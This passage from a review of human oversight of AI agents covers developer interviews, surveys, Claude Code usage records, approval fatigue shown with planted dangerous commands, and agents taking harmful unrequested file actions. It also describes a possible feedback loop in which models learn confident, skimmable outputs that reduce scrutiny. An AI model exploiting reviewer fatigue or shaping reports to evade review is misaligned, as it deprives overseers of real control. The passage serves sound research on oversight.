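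The opposing worry is that feeling in control can give users false assurance. Gamblers bet more when they place the bet themselves, even though the odds are the same. Data analysts felt more in control when they could edit an AI's assumptions, but the number of tasks they completed did not reliably increase.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a similar problem when they repeated the student-forecasting task with 292 people. Participants chose between estimates from a model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimates unchanged, and others could adjust them.

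| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the submitted forecasts (0–100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

People who could adjust the estimates were more confident but slightly less accurate, by 0.6 percentiles, so their extra confidence was unjustified. They changed 60% of the estimates with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes when they did intervene. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". That is a little harsh, because the largest errors probably involved students whose results were surprising given their profiles. Participants saw only those profiles, so even careful participants would have missed many of these errors.

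The two sets of forecasting results conflict less than they appear to, because the participants had different alternatives. Dietvorst's participants could reject the model altogether, so a little control kept them from doing something worse. Sele and Chugunova's participants had to start from someone's estimate, and their changes mostly added error. If an organisation is going to use a system anyway, the benefit of preventing rejection largely disappears, and adjustments help only if the person has information that the system lacks.

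In generative work, people often know something the system doesn't, as the officer did about the meaning of "cost", so their control over the request or the outline can be real as well as felt. But the officer may know no more than the system about whether a figure on page nine is right, and a button for approving it would add little except confidence. The argument from responsibility also depends on the distinction between real and felt control, since it would be unfair to hold a writer responsible for a paragraph because they had moved a slider that had no effect.

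## Observations of how people oversee generative systems at work

In most of the experiments so far, researchers set the task and often planted the errors. At work, people decide whether and when to check. Interviews, surveys, student journals and usage records show what they decide. These sources seldom show whether the result was correct, because nobody checks the finished work against known correct answers.

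### When developers check a software agent

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents at least once a week. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Before giving an agent a task, some developers exercised pre-generation control by writing standing instructions or listing files it must never delete. Others left the settings unchanged. Many developers then planned the work with the agent, correcting its draft design or splitting a large job into pieces they could test separately. They put effort into this mid-generation control partly to avoid repairs later. One had learned "as a hard lesson" to stay involved, after an agent made a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later.

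The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Stepping in also didn't work very well. One developer found that an agent did not recover when redirected, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Gulati and colleagues' experiment also suggests that stepping in late helps little, since agents that learned their goal late did little better than agents that never learned it.

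The developers talked most about reviewing finished code, and how thoroughly they reviewed it depended on what it was for. One who contributed to a large shared system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that would soon be thrown away. After asking an agent for a correction, the developer had to review everything again, because the agent might also have changed something else.

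A later study suggests that more people step in during a run. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. The table shows how the 107 who answered the oversight questions said they supervised agents, with several answers allowed.

| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69% |
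| Check the result at the end | 52% |
| Set limits in advance | 50% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40% |
| Review changes step by step | 31% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can interrupt an agent now and then without watching it continuously. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they sometimes let the agent run largely unwatched, and 70% paid closer attention to important or risky work. Deadlines reduced attention. One interviewee with three hours left said they would read nothing, test the program and release it if it worked.

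Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript and classified each important decision as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions.

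The records fit the developers' accounts of putting effort into plans and leaving the details to the agent. But they are better evidence that users direct the agent than that they verify its work, because a user can decide what to build without checking that the agent built it.

Anthropic also estimated how often sessions succeeded. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained solid evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Users rated as novices at the task met this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. The comparison is partly circular, because the model rated expertise from the same transcript, using signs such as whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The measure can also count a session as a success when it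 contains an error no one noticed.

### Shortcuts in reviewing code

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers took when they had more code than they could review. The first was to judge the work by its plan. One developer read the plan and the result but did not care what the agent did in between. This saves time only if the agent carries out its plan properly, and the agent in the experiment on everyday tasks often failed to do so.

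Others relied on tests. One developer thought nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. The risk is a silent error that the tests don't cover, like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment.

Developers also skimmed function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked it to draw. These can reveal a missing component, but the summary may repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

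The last shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer did not know well, where reviewers are least able to notice mistakes. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement gives some reassurance against random errors, but much less against both agents misreading an ambiguous request.

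Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not as laziness. That seems fair, but the interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut let through. The interviewees were also experienced developers at well-funded companies, and people who know less about how agents fail might take the same shortcuts with worse results.

### How students respond to imperfect output

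Beginners seem to spend more effort making output suitable than correcting errors. In another paper called *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) studied 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney, who recorded 962 exchanges with AI in journals over ten weeks. The students rated 82% of the outputs perfect. They had to describe how they dealt with the flaws in the other 172, and the researchers could classify what they did in 149 of these cases.

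| Response | Share of classified cases |
|---|---|
| Edited the output | 51% |
| Rewrote the prompt | 28% |
| Asked the AI to explain or clarify | 13% |
| Rejected the output | 7% |

Direct editing was almost twice as common as prompting again. The students who asked for an explanation mostly wanted to understand the output, which might help them decide what to do next.

In 74% of the 172 cases, the output did not suit the task, for example because it was too general, too complicated or beyond the scope of the project. Only 17% involved an error of fact, logic or form. Most of the problems these students noticed were closer to failures of intent alignment than of correctness. The course probably contributed, since it taught design and requirements more than programming.

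The AI may have made more errors than the students' ratings suggest. Nobody checked the outputs independently, so the students may have missed some errors. They also had a reason to rate generously, since a perfect rating spared them from describing an intervention. Some may have adapted outputs they had rated perfect, and the journals did not require them to report doing so.

Students were also less confident in their judgment when they noticed a flaw. When the same student rated one output perfect and another slightly flawed, their confidence in their ability to judge the flawed one was lower by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. A reviewer who has found one mistake may reasonably wonder what else is wrong. But this also means that the students were most confident about the outputs they left alone, including any whose errors they had missed.

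### Where organisations put the human step

Individual developers and students can change their habits from one task to the next. An organisation has to decide in advance who checks what. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied how eight organisations, some in regulated industries and some not, used generative AI. They found three recurring arrangements:

- The AI makes a recommendation, and the person who will use it verifies it.
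- People do the core work, and the AI contributes at structured checkpoints.
- The AI carries out a sequence of steps, while people supervise at set gates and handle exceptions.

The council officer could produce the school-meals report in any of these ways: check a finished draft, write the report with the AI's help on particular sections, or let the AI do everything but require approval of the outline and the final text. In the second case, the officer would probably notice the misreading of "cost" while writing. In the third, whether the officer catches it depends largely on whether it is visible at the points of approval.

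Ozturk and Hartzel argue that uniform oversight fails because tasks differ, and they link six task characteristics to the oversight arrangements that organisations consider workable. These arrangements may still let errors through, so the framework is better evidence of what organisations can sustain than of what keeps their output correct.

Many automated workflows have no human gate. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 publicly shared workflows that used a language model in n8n, a tool for connecting programs and online services. It traced whether the model's output could reach an external action, such as sending an email or updating a database, and what stood in between.

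| Path from the model's output | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches an external action through a software step, such as a condition | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Reaches an external action with no step of either kind detected | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Reaches an external action through an explicit human step | 167 | 2.8% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| The model's step could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

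Leaving out the last two rows raises the share with a human step only to 3.9%. In one of the 167 workflows with such a step, a language model improves a submitted text, and the workflow sends the finished version to a person for approval by email or Slack message. If the person approves, the workflow publishes the text. If nobody answers in time, it alerts a manager instead of treating silence as consent.

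The true amount of human checking could be higher or lower than these figures suggest. A workflow that saves a reply as a draft email has no explicit approval step, but a person still has to read and send it. But Tang and colleagues counted a workflow as having human control if any of its paths did. Many public workflows are examples that companies may alter before using them. The analysis therefore shows that people rarely build approval into the workflows they share, but not how often anyone reviews the output in practice.

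### How approval becomes a habit

Coding agents often ask for permission before changing a file or running a command. Each request is a chance to prevent harm, but a user can receive hundreds in a day. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

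People stay more careful with some requests than with others. About three-quarters of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These answers may overstate their care, since people might not notice how little they read.

Vendors' records depend less on memory. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. If 97% of the requested commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so the rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

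Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, the decline is consistent with approval becoming a habit.

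Anthropic also ran an automatic check on the commands, which blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers stopped only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. In August 2026, the company made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users are now asked to approve each action only if they choose to be, or if the check repeatedly blocks the agent's actions.

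Evidence from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is harder to interpret because people chose which mode to use, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

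Many users had already found ways to avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off, and nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to allow some commands automatically. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when setting rules in advance, but the study simulated only one day, which gave them little time to tire of being asked.

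Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed accidents, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the request was too uninformative to help. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains, so even an alert user could approve something harmful.

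Unlike most field evidence, these reports record bad outcomes. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered what they had lost, the harm was permanent. But people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a session in which nothing went wrong, so the reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to an accident.

Zhong and colleagues propose that people review an agent's work after it runs commands instead of before. Their system, YoloFS, holds back the agent's changes to files until the user has seen and accepted them. It asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password, which nobody can undo. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. A list of changed files is also easier to judge than a command whose effects the user has to predict.

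Timing and content may also explain why users treat plans differently from commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans come less often and concern what the user wants, which the user is well placed to judge. The difference is good evidence that people engage with plans, but weaker evidence that they improve them. Users may reject a plan just to add a request, and people in the experiment on everyday tasks sometimes made correct plans worse.

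### Whether agents push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces more information than a person can follow, wears down the person's attention with repeated requests, and does the work that would have kept the person's skills in practice. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

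They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work and train models on it, the models may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but say these may not be enough because tired people may not read them. Salerno and colleagues' survey supports this. In it, 42% of respondents said they sometimes read less of an agent's reasoning, or skipped it, because of time, fatigue or too much information.

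The field data strongly support the claim about attention. The planted commands are the clearest evidence, and the developers' shortcuts fit the same pattern. There is less support for the idea that people are giving up oversight altogether. Anthropic figures from February 2026, reported by Blockchain News, show that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have switched from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

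This interpretation is plausible but not certain. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may simply have learned to change the setting. People who complete 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Mitchell and colleagues. According to The Decoder, the company describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Both views could be right, since an agent may be able to work alone for longer while the person responsible for it becomes less able to notice when it goes wrong.

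The figures suggest that people are withdrawing from overseeing individual actions more than from overseeing plans. They still make most of the planning decisions and reject many of the plans they see. This is reasonable for mistakes that are visible in a plan, but it leaves mistakes in execution to automatic checks and a final review. A check for dangerous commands, for example, would not stop an agent from collecting the wrong data for the council.

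None of these sources tests whether supervising agents erodes skill over the long term. The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% happened within a session, so it probably reflects habit or fatigue rather than lost ability. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. A good test would be to do this with the same people for a year and compare them with colleagues who had worked without agents, though it would also be a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

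The feedback loop is also untested, but there is reason to take it seriously. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A model trained on such approvals would learn from decisions that people had not really considered.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires people to keep meaningful control over high-risk AI systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite Article 14, which covers human oversight, as requiring that overseers can understand a system's limitations and detect anomalies. Mitchell and colleagues, summarizing the Act, add that people must be able to interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, intervene in the system, and override, reverse or disregard the output.

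These abilities apply at different stages of a pipeline. Monitoring and intervening matter while a system is running, whereas interpreting and overriding mostly concern its output. None of them specifically requires a person to approve a plan, although an editable plan could make it easier to intervene in time.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision point. An approval button lets a reviewer stop an action, but most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command even though they could have stopped it.
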